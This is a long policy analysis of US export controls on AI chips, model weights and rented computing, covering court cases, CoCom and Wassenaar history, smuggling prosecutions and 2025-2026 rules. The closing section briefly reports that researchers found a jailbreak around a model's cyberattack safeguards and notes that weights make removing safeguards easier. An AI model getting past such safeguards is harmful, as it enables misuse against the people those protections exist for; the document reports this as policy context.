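In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York accepted that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs because the order was aimed at what the program did. If judges treated model weights the same way, the government would have to show that releasing a model caused a real danger and that the control would reduce it. A ban on a model that could help people attack computer networks would be easier to defend if no comparable model were available from abroad.

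If a court found that weights were close enough to expression, BIS would also have a procedural problem, because its licensing system still has the main faults that Fletcher identified in 1999. Congress could fix these for published weights by setting clear criteria and short deadlines and letting applicants go to court. The government could instead try to prove that a particular release would cause direct and immediate harm to national security, but it did not attempt this against Bernstein.

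In April 2026, scholars were still debating whether model weights are protected expression, a question examined in *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026). Recent litigation over AI and speech has also dealt with other matters, such as forced disclosure. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Elon Musk's company xAI had argued that the law compelled it to speak. The judge thought xAI might still win later, and the company appealed. However, a ruling on forced disclosure would not settle whether a developer has a right to release weights.

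### Sending weights privately

The case for protection is much weaker when a company sends weights to a foreign customer under a confidentiality agreement. The company has published nothing, so the EAR's exclusion does not apply. The same is true if it gives the weights only to approved researchers who promise not to pass them on, even if it calls the release "open." Terms that limit only how people may use a model are harder to classify, because the exclusion depends on whether people can share the model.

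Private communication can still be protected speech. A scientist who sends code to a foreign colleague may be explaining an idea, and Fletcher worried about rules that restricted such exchanges. But she distinguished scientific ideas from encryption products. A company that delivers weights for a customer to install is supplying a product. The customer wants to run the model and usually is not interested in any ideas the weights might express.

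Courts have long allowed the government to license technical help of this kind. *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) involved an American company that had shared missile-related know-how with a French firm. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the government could control information that directly helps foreigners obtain weapons, but read the rules narrowly so they would not cover ordinary scientific exchange. A license requirement for confidential transfers of specified model weights would fit that approach fairly well. The First Amendment objection would be much stronger if BIS applied the same requirement to a researcher explaining to a foreign colleague how a model works.

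## Working with allies and catching illegal shipments

Even an export control that holds up in court does little good if another country sells the same thing. By the mid-1980s some foreign buyers were avoiding American parts because using them could bring their products under US law. Wallerstein and Snyder cite a consultant's estimate that export controls cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, including lost sales to friendly countries.

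The United States could control exports of a technology alone only when it had a near-monopoly on it, and otherwise needed other governments to impose and enforce the same control.

### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its main European allies set up a group of senior officials to agree on what to embargo. Its working committee, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), met in Paris and covered exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. A second committee covered exports to China from 1952, according to Fergusson and colleagues. CoCom eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

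CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Its members agreed on three lists, for weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods, and each government then wrote the lists into its own law and issued its own licenses. Every member had to consent to any change to a list, and to any exception allowing a member to sell a listed item to a communist country. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to a Polish university, France had to submit the case in Paris, where any other member could block it.

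In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that didn't cooperate. The threat was strong while Western Europe was rebuilding with American money, but much weaker once the region had recovered. The United States also controlled many items that CoCom did not. The allies came closest to the American position after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when they agreed to stop proposing exceptions for the Soviet Union.

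### The Soviet pipeline

That agreement did not cover ordinary gas equipment. In the early 1980s, West European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline of about 2,800 miles that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The US government worried that its allies would come to depend on Soviet gas. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, Ronald Reagan stopped American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

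The pipeline needed about 125 gas turbines, which British, West German and Italian firms were building around rotors from General Electric. The ban stopped GE from supplying rotors, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique could make them under a GE license. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the controls to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms using American licenses, even if they had already signed contracts.

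The European governments saw this as an attempt to apply American law in their countries. Britain barred companies from complying, and France ordered them to honor their contracts. Dresser France had built compressors for the pipeline. Its parent company in Dallas told it to stop work, but the French government ordered it to deliver, and three compressors left Le Havre on August 26. The Commerce Department then barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology.

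Reagan withdrew the controls on November 13, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied being part of any such agreement. The Soviet Union completed the pipeline.

In this dispute, the allies shared no security interest with Washington strong enough to outweigh the contracts. They could also point out that Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the dispute left them suspicious of American motives for years. None of them later agreed to follow the United States in conducting intrusive inspections of foreign buyers or requiring permission for reexports. In 1985 Congress gave existing contracts some protection from new foreign-policy controls.

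### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The allies agreed that the Soviet Union should not have the most advanced machine tools, but the control failed in this case because companies lied and their governments didn't check carefully.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four very large milling machines. Each could move its cutting tools and the workpiece along nine axes, which made it suitable for shaping ship propellers. CoCom barred sales of machines this capable, so the company told the Japanese government it was exporting a simpler two-axis model. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computerized controllers. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine delivered four smaller five-axis machines in 1984.

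A former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal, not an inspector, exposed the sale by writing to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and they accepted the denial until the United States produced more evidence. The story became public in early 1987. A Japanese court later fined the company and gave two of its executives suspended prison sentences. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had also supplied controllers for machines that other West European firms sold to the Soviet Union, some of them in the 1970s.

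Investigators proved that the companies had sold the machines and falsified documents, and that the machines had reached a Soviet shipyard. American officials also asserted that the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter and therefore harder to track. Some members of Congress put the cost of recovering the lost advantage as high as $30 billion.

Toshiba Machine's equipment may well have helped the Soviet Union make better propellers faster, but the public evidence doesn't show how much difference it made. A more precisely cut propeller makes less noise, and Soviet submarines did become quieter, but the US Navy had noticed quieter ones by the late 1970s, before Toshiba Machine delivered anything. Noise also depends on a propeller's design and on how well the hull isolates the engines. A spy ring run by the American naval officer John Walker had also given Soviet designers a reason to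 reduce noise, by revealing how easily the US Navy could follow their submarines.

The scandal's political effect is clearer. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and in 1988 Congress imposed trade sanctions on the companies. The scandal broke two months after a National Academies panel documented how much the controls cost American exporters. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the scandal ended any serious attempt to loosen the controls under Reagan.

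### Wassenaar and Russia's veto

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it closed on March 31, 1994. Its members had begun negotiating a replacement in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Western governments now wanted to give Russia better access to advanced technology, and Russia became a founding member of the new group.

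The Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, still changes its lists by consensus, but each government decides for itself whether to license an export. If the United States refuses to license a machine tool for a factory in Pakistan, it reports the refusal to the other members. Germany can still approve the same sale, though it is supposed to notify them afterward. Under CoCom, the United States could have blocked a comparable sale to a communist country.

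The consensus rule has been a larger problem since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia kept the members from agreeing on any significant additions to the lists in 2023 or 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech*. Proposals to control quantum computers and machines for 3D-printing metal failed. The other members cannot easily expel Russia. WorldECR (2024) reported that Russia would not vote for its own removal and values its power to veto proposals that could harm it.

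The United States and its partners have therefore started to adopt matching controls outside Wassenaar. On September 6, 2024, BIS issued controls on quantum, chip and 3D-printing technology, with a license exception for countries that had comparable rules. Fortnam (2024) called the exception novel in *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners*. It gives other governments a reason to adopt such rules, since their companies can buy the American items more easily if they do. By the time CSIS published *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, Japan, Australia and nine European countries had adopted or announced similar controls.

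The European Commission followed on September 8, 2025, by adding quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's common list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes this as a way around Russia's veto. Countries in this looser coalition can act without Russia, but they have no single list and no procedure for settling disagreements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 that American and allied controls still differed, particularly on chipmaking equipment and its components. It was using trade agreements to get other countries to align their controls and cooperate on enforcement.

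### End-use checks and the Entity List

Governments that agree on a control still have to find out where the goods go. BIS does this partly through end-use checks. In a pre-license check, an official investigates a foreign buyer before the shipment. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits afterward to see whether the item is where it should be and whether the buyer is using it as promised.

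BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 after shipment. Export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. Only 11 of these officers were in place in 2025, according to a House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki. If these 11 did all of that work, they averaged almost 150 checks each, and often worked in several countries. BIS asked Congress for enough money to have 30 officers abroad in fiscal year 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025).

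The host government also has to let the officers in, which has long been a problem in China. In October 2022 BIS announced a policy to pressure governments that refuse. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which stops exporters from using license exceptions to ship to it and requires extra paperwork. If the government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

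BIS reported adding 142 names to the Entity List in 2025. Listing a company makes it harder for honest sellers to supply it, but the listed company can create a new company or reorganize an old one. In November 2020, for example, Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The suspended affiliates rule would have covered subsidiaries but not a business that a listed company had genuinely sold.

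### The foreign direct product rule

Like Reagan's 1982 controls, the foreign direct product rule restricts what foreign companies may sell. In 2020 BIS extended it to chips that any company made for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment. All advanced chip factories use some American equipment, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

France had ordered Dresser to deliver, but no government gave TSMC such an order. TSMC also depended on American suppliers for tools it would need for years, whereas the pipeline companies mostly had to complete equipment they already knew how to make. The United States has since tried to avoid a repeat of the 1982 dispute by negotiating with its allies. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment closer to those of the United States. When BIS extended the rule to more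 of this equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries with similar policies.

A foreign manufacturer can follow the rule only if it knows who its customer is. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had apparently made for another Chinese company. BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls.

### Penalties

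BIS reported a sharp rise in enforcement in 2025.

| | Calendar year 2024 | Calendar year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

A few large cases can account for most of an increase like this. In July 2025 the design-software company Cadence agreed to a $95 million civil penalty, nearly 90% of that year's civil total, for exports to Chinese parties on the Entity List. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for selling chipmaking equipment to a company on the list. BIS has imposed only one larger penalty of its own, $300 million on Seagate in 2023 for sales to Huawei of hard drives covered by the foreign direct product rule.

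BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, but not all of these cases were about technology. Those convicted included people who smuggled guns to Mexico and a woman who received 16 years in prison in a case about aircraft and cocaine. BIS also detained 705 shipments and seized 232.

Companies usually violate the EAR only if they export something without a required license, but several important restrictions depend on what the seller knew about the end use. The Congressional Research Service notes that this knowledge requirement limits companies' liability when their products are diverted. The requirement gives sellers some reason not to ask about end use, although BIS has published lists of warning signs that it expects them to investigate.

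### How smugglers moved AI servers

The largest AI-chip smuggling case so far shows the difficulties inspectors face. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a California server maker, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The defendants were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The account below comes from the prosecutors, chiefly from *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

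The servers traveled as follows:

1. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan.
3. From there they went to the Southeast Asian company.
4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

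Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, held up shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the customer had enough data-center space. The conspirators also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers and used some of them in an August 2025 company audit.

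In December 2025 a Commerce Department official carried out a post-shipment verification. Before the visit, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, then moved them to the dummies. A surveillance camera recorded them. Sun also lied to the official during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported by The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

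When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not explain what had first alerted them. The inspection may have helped expose the scheme, but it came about seven months after the half-billion dollars' worth of servers had gone to China. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

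More is public about how investigators in Operation Gatekeeper detected an earlier set of schemes. The Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. He and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*). More than $50 million of the money came from China.

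BIS investigators seized one shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 because its paperwork misdescribed the goods, CyberScoop reported. On May 12 an undercover agent at a New Jersey warehouse watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN." Agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Prosecutors say the workers took instructions from Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman. He and another defendant, Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

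The Justice Department announced the case on the same day in December 2025 that Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Smuggling cases continued under the new policy. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

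### Enforcement when the item is a file

Smugglers of AI chips need warehouses, trucks, labels and customs forms, any of which can expose them, while someone copying a file needs none of these. Partial enforcement is also much less effective for files. If agents stop four out of five chip shipments, the buyer gets a fifth of the computing power, but a single successful transfer of a model's weights gives the buyer the whole model.

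End-use checks have only a weak equivalent for AI models. An inspector could visit a foreign data center licensed to hold a model, examine its security and read its access logs, but couldn't confirm that nobody had made another copy. Seizure has almost no equivalent, because agents who find a copied file on one computer can't know whether other copies remain.

The tools that carry over best to software are those that act on the seller. A software company can check a customer against the Entity List as easily as a chipmaker can, and it has just as much to lose from a large fine. Cadence's penalty covered software as well as hardware. Makers of commercial design software can stop providing updates, support and license keys if they discover a problem, but a customer who has received a model's weights can keep running the model without further help.

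These methods do little about the theft of model weights. Hsu and his associates left records of bank transfers, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly left messages about quantities and destinations. A company that secretly sold its weights would probably leave similar evidence. But a hacker who copied them would have no contract or export papers to falsify, so the developer's own security would have to prevent the theft or detect it in time.

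## Controls on AI model weights and remote computing in 2025 and 2026

BIS first put AI model weights on the Commerce Control List in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, was part of an interim final rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which also required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies. BIS never enforced the rule. In November 2026 it repealed the rule and issued another, aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips in third countries.

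### What 4E091 covered

Officials chose to control weights because the rest of a model is harder to keep secret. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or competitors can reconstruct them, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove a model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help make biological weapons, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

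The entry covered any value a model learned in training if the training took 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) or more operations. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. Elsewhere in the same notice, BIS wrote "more than" 10²⁶, which would exclude a model trained with exactly that many operations.

BIS justified the threshold much as the Stanford studies had recommended for computers. It thought controlling smaller models would be ineffective because companies already stored them all over the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

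The number of operations was only a proxy for a model's capability, though, and BIS promised to consider better measures. It also believed that private developers' algorithms let them get more capability from the same amount of computing than open developers could. If so, a company with good enough methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold.

Two notes narrowed the entry. One excluded published weights. It also let a company train a published model further and keep the result private, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

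The other note excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would in practice rise to 3 × 10²⁶. Officials therefore wouldn't have needed to write a new rule each time open models improved, as they had when computers improved. But someone had to estimate the number of operations, which depends on how efficient the developer is assumed to be. Because the test compared operations rather than abilities, an inefficient developer could also use 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model worse than the published one and still need a license. Companies could classify their own models or ask BIS for a ruling.

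### Licenses, storage and foreign-made weights

A company needed a license to send covered weights to any other country, even Canada, which BIS had exempted from its encryption and geospatial-software controls. BIS presumed approval for recipients based in 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, and denial for all other recipients. A license exception let companies from the United States and those partners store weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, if the site met security standards.

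AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the standards in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A data center had to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave those machines. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a model that fills two terabytes, this restriction would have applied to any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes per second.

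BIS classed weights as technology, so showing them to a foreign employee would normally have been a deemed export. The rule exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. An American laboratory therefore didn't need a license under this entry to show weights to Chinese engineers on its permanent staff.

The rule also covered weights that foreigners trained abroad. A new foreign direct product rule treated a data center as a factory and its chips as major parts of that factory. Any 4E091 weights trained on chips subject to the EAR, such as Nvidia's advanced chips, were therefore subject to the EAR too. A developer couldn't remove the weights from control by training them further on uncontrolled machines.

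Suppose matching the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Under these provisions, the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶ operations, and the allowance for extra training would have been 2.25 × 10²⁵.

| Model | Planned transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A California company trains a private model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations | To its own data center in Brazil | No license if the site meets the security standards |
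| The same model | To a Brazilian bank's servers | License needed, presumption of denial |
| A Texas company adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ | To the same bank | No license; the total is above 10²⁶, but the extra training is within the allowance |
| The Texas company adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead | To the same bank | License needed, presumption of denial |
| An Indian company trains a private model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in Mumbai, on Nvidia chips | To its own office in Kenya | US license needed, presumption of denial |

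If a rival then published a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, none of these transfers would need a license under the entry.

The California company could also have posted its weights online, where anyone, including the bank, could download them without a license. BIS thought it acceptable to restrict a sale to one known customer while leaving public release unrestricted, because the best open models were weaker than the best private ones. Companies also have a commercial reason not to give their best models away. But if open developers had caught up, the exclusion for weaker models would have left almost nothing for the entry to control.

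The bank could also use the California company's model over the internet. The rule put no new limits on access to a running model.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Much of the opposition concerned chips. Most countries outside the favored group could each receive chips totaling 790 million TPP (total processing performance) from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, although approved data centers could get more. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule set quotas on mainstream products regardless of their use, and it rejected BIS's claim to be addressing only the starkest risks. This complaint is fair for the chip quotas but weaker for 4E091, which BIS aimed at the next generation of models.

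On May 13, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. This only started the process. In one version of the announcement, the department said it had "initiated" a rescission, and in the other it said "announced." The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the department confirmed to GAO in January 2026. Many writers have nevertheless treated the announcement as the repeal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), for example, says that BIS rescinded the rule in 2025.

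Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO in November 2025 whether the department should have sent the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a rule to both houses and to GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to reject it. The department argued that its announcement was only a first step and not a final action.

In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, GAO agreed that the rescission planned in the announcement was not yet final. But it found that the decision not to enforce was complete, applied to every exporter and changed what companies had to do in practice, so it was a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The department had weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact" on the market.

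The decision did not restart enforcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge the risk for themselves. A company that exported covered weights without a license in this period was relying on a press release that contradicted the published regulations.

The delay also caused confusion about the 2023 license requirement for advanced chips sent to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Holland & Knight explained that the Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement to another section of the EAR, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS therefore had to confirm, within weeks of GAO's decision, that it still applied.

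BIS withdrew the replacement rule from White House review in March 2026. The rule's entry in the government's regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), described a plan to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined framework. BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. The repeal removed the country tiers, the special approvals for data centers, 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

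### How Chinese companies came to rent chips

By then BIS was more concerned about rented computing. After it tightened the chip controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Data centers there sold computing time to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips.

BIS's own advice suggested that this was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes guidance in which BIS had told companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

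The Diffusion Rule would have restricted some rentals through conditions on the hardware. A company that received chips under the exception for close partners had to promise not to rent them to customers from outside the favored group for training a 4E091 model. Cloud providers elsewhere had to treat such a customer as a warning sign and ask whether it planned to export the weights. Both kinds of provider needed to know how large a model the customer was training.

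When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued a policy statement. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the statement listed as a warning sign a data center receiving chips to train models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such models risked being added to the Entity List. But BIS set no general limit on how much computing power a Chinese company could rent.

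### The 12 million TPP limit

BIS released a rule with such a limit on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The announcement credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes that as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the US if it knows the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. BIS will review applications case by case.

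An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the rounder figure of 750. For Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is about 330 chips.

That is much less computing power than the largest training runs use. Dividing TPP by 16 gives a chip's speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, so 12 million TPP allows at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A company that achieved 40% of that speed would need more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. It could still train smaller models or run existing ones for many users.

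WilmerHale calls the limit notably low because the Diffusion Rule let a company receive more than twice as much computing power a year without a license. The comparison is loose because Chinese companies were never eligible for that allowance.

Clustering weakened the computer controls of the 1990s, and BIS tries to prevent a similar problem by counting "linked data centers" together. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole, even if only a digital network connects them. A provider with 500 H100s in Tokyo and 500 in Osaka would exceed the limit if it ran them as one system for a Chinese customer. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers.

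The requirement also applies after the chips arrive. If a Norwegian data center buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license from BIS even though the chips have not moved. Operators that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt. Data centers inside the United States appear to fall outside the requirement, because it depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country.

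### Customer checks and the recommender exception

A chip supplier has to find out whether a data center screens its customers, including for ownership or control by companies or people based in the restricted countries. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, Holland & Knight expects BIS to presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. Even when no license is required, the supplier must tell the recipient that a later change of use could require one.

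The checks extend to the customer's customers. A Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as a route to that company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking. But the supplier, the data center and the Singaporean firm may each be in a different country, and the supplier has no contract with the Chinese company.

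BIS exempted computing that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems," which rank or suggest products and content, such as videos in a social media feed. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H100 chips to choose which shoes to show each visitor, but would lose the exemption if it also used the chips to run a chatbot that answered customers' questions.

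The exemption may be as hard to police as the limits on computer use were in the 1990s, because a company can switch rented chips from ranking videos to training a language model without moving any hardware.

### The five added countries

BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips sent for any purpose to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than other countries to let chips reach prohibited users. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report identifying the buyer, product and quantity.

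According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will judge applications partly on each country's own export controls and how well that country cooperates on enforcement, so a government can improve its companies' chances by changing its policies. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it has threatened to respond to evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

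The rule also covers chip manufacturers, which may not know who will end up with the chips they make, as happened when a TSMC-made chip ended up in a Huawei processor. Manufacturers now need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized." Designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so they need BIS's specific approval. Holland & Knight expects this requirement to disrupt their business immediately.

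### Whether BIS can control rented computing

ECRA lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and BIS had advised that selling computing time was none of these. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's powers and has not passed it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule without such a law. BIS's support for the bill makes its present position harder to defend, although agencies sometimes support bills that only confirm powers they already claim.

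BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls." The rule controls the chips rather than their rental, and BIS has long made exports depend on how the buyer will use an item. This is a good argument for applying the rule to new shipments.

BIS's argument is less convincing for chips that a foreign company already owns. For these, BIS relies on the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. It treats a switch from permitted to prohibited computing as such a change, even though the chips stay in the same building with the same owner. The definition's wording allows this reading, but a data center operator could answer that it is still renting out chips and only the customer is different. BIS's argument is weakest for its requirement that existing providers get licenses within 90 days, because, as WilmerHale notes, BIS did not specify which prohibition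 those licenses would lift.

A company that sued would still have difficulty winning because ECRA limits court review, and showing that BIS had changed its position would not be enough.

The 2023 rule required a license for chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now makes the more doubtful claim that this phrase always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company bought them or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

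Earlier BIS texts give little support for this reading. When BIS restated the clause in January 2025, its example was a Chinese-owned cloud provider operating outside China, not a Malaysian provider with Chinese customers. In May 2025 it described training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of weapons or military-intelligence use, but didn't say that many of these arrangements already needed a license. BIS can reply that a rule can cover more than its example, and that its reading applies only to a data center's main user. But a company that relied on the published advice about computing services had good reason to think it was obeying the law.

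BIS has given existing providers 90 days to get licenses, and it is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, four weeks before that deadline. At BIS's average speed in 2025, a provider that applied immediately would get a decision in time. But most of the technology firms in the early 2026 survey reported average waits of more than 180 days.

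## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license for foreigners to use two AI models over the internet. This went further than the November 2026 rule, which restricts rented computing by controlling the chips. The models' developer, the American company Anthropic, could not tell which customers were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government had never used export controls to stop access to a running AI model. The department lifted the requirement after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

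### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against use in cyberattacks, and Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a few organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. A week earlier, Donald Trump had ordered agencies to create a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

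Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

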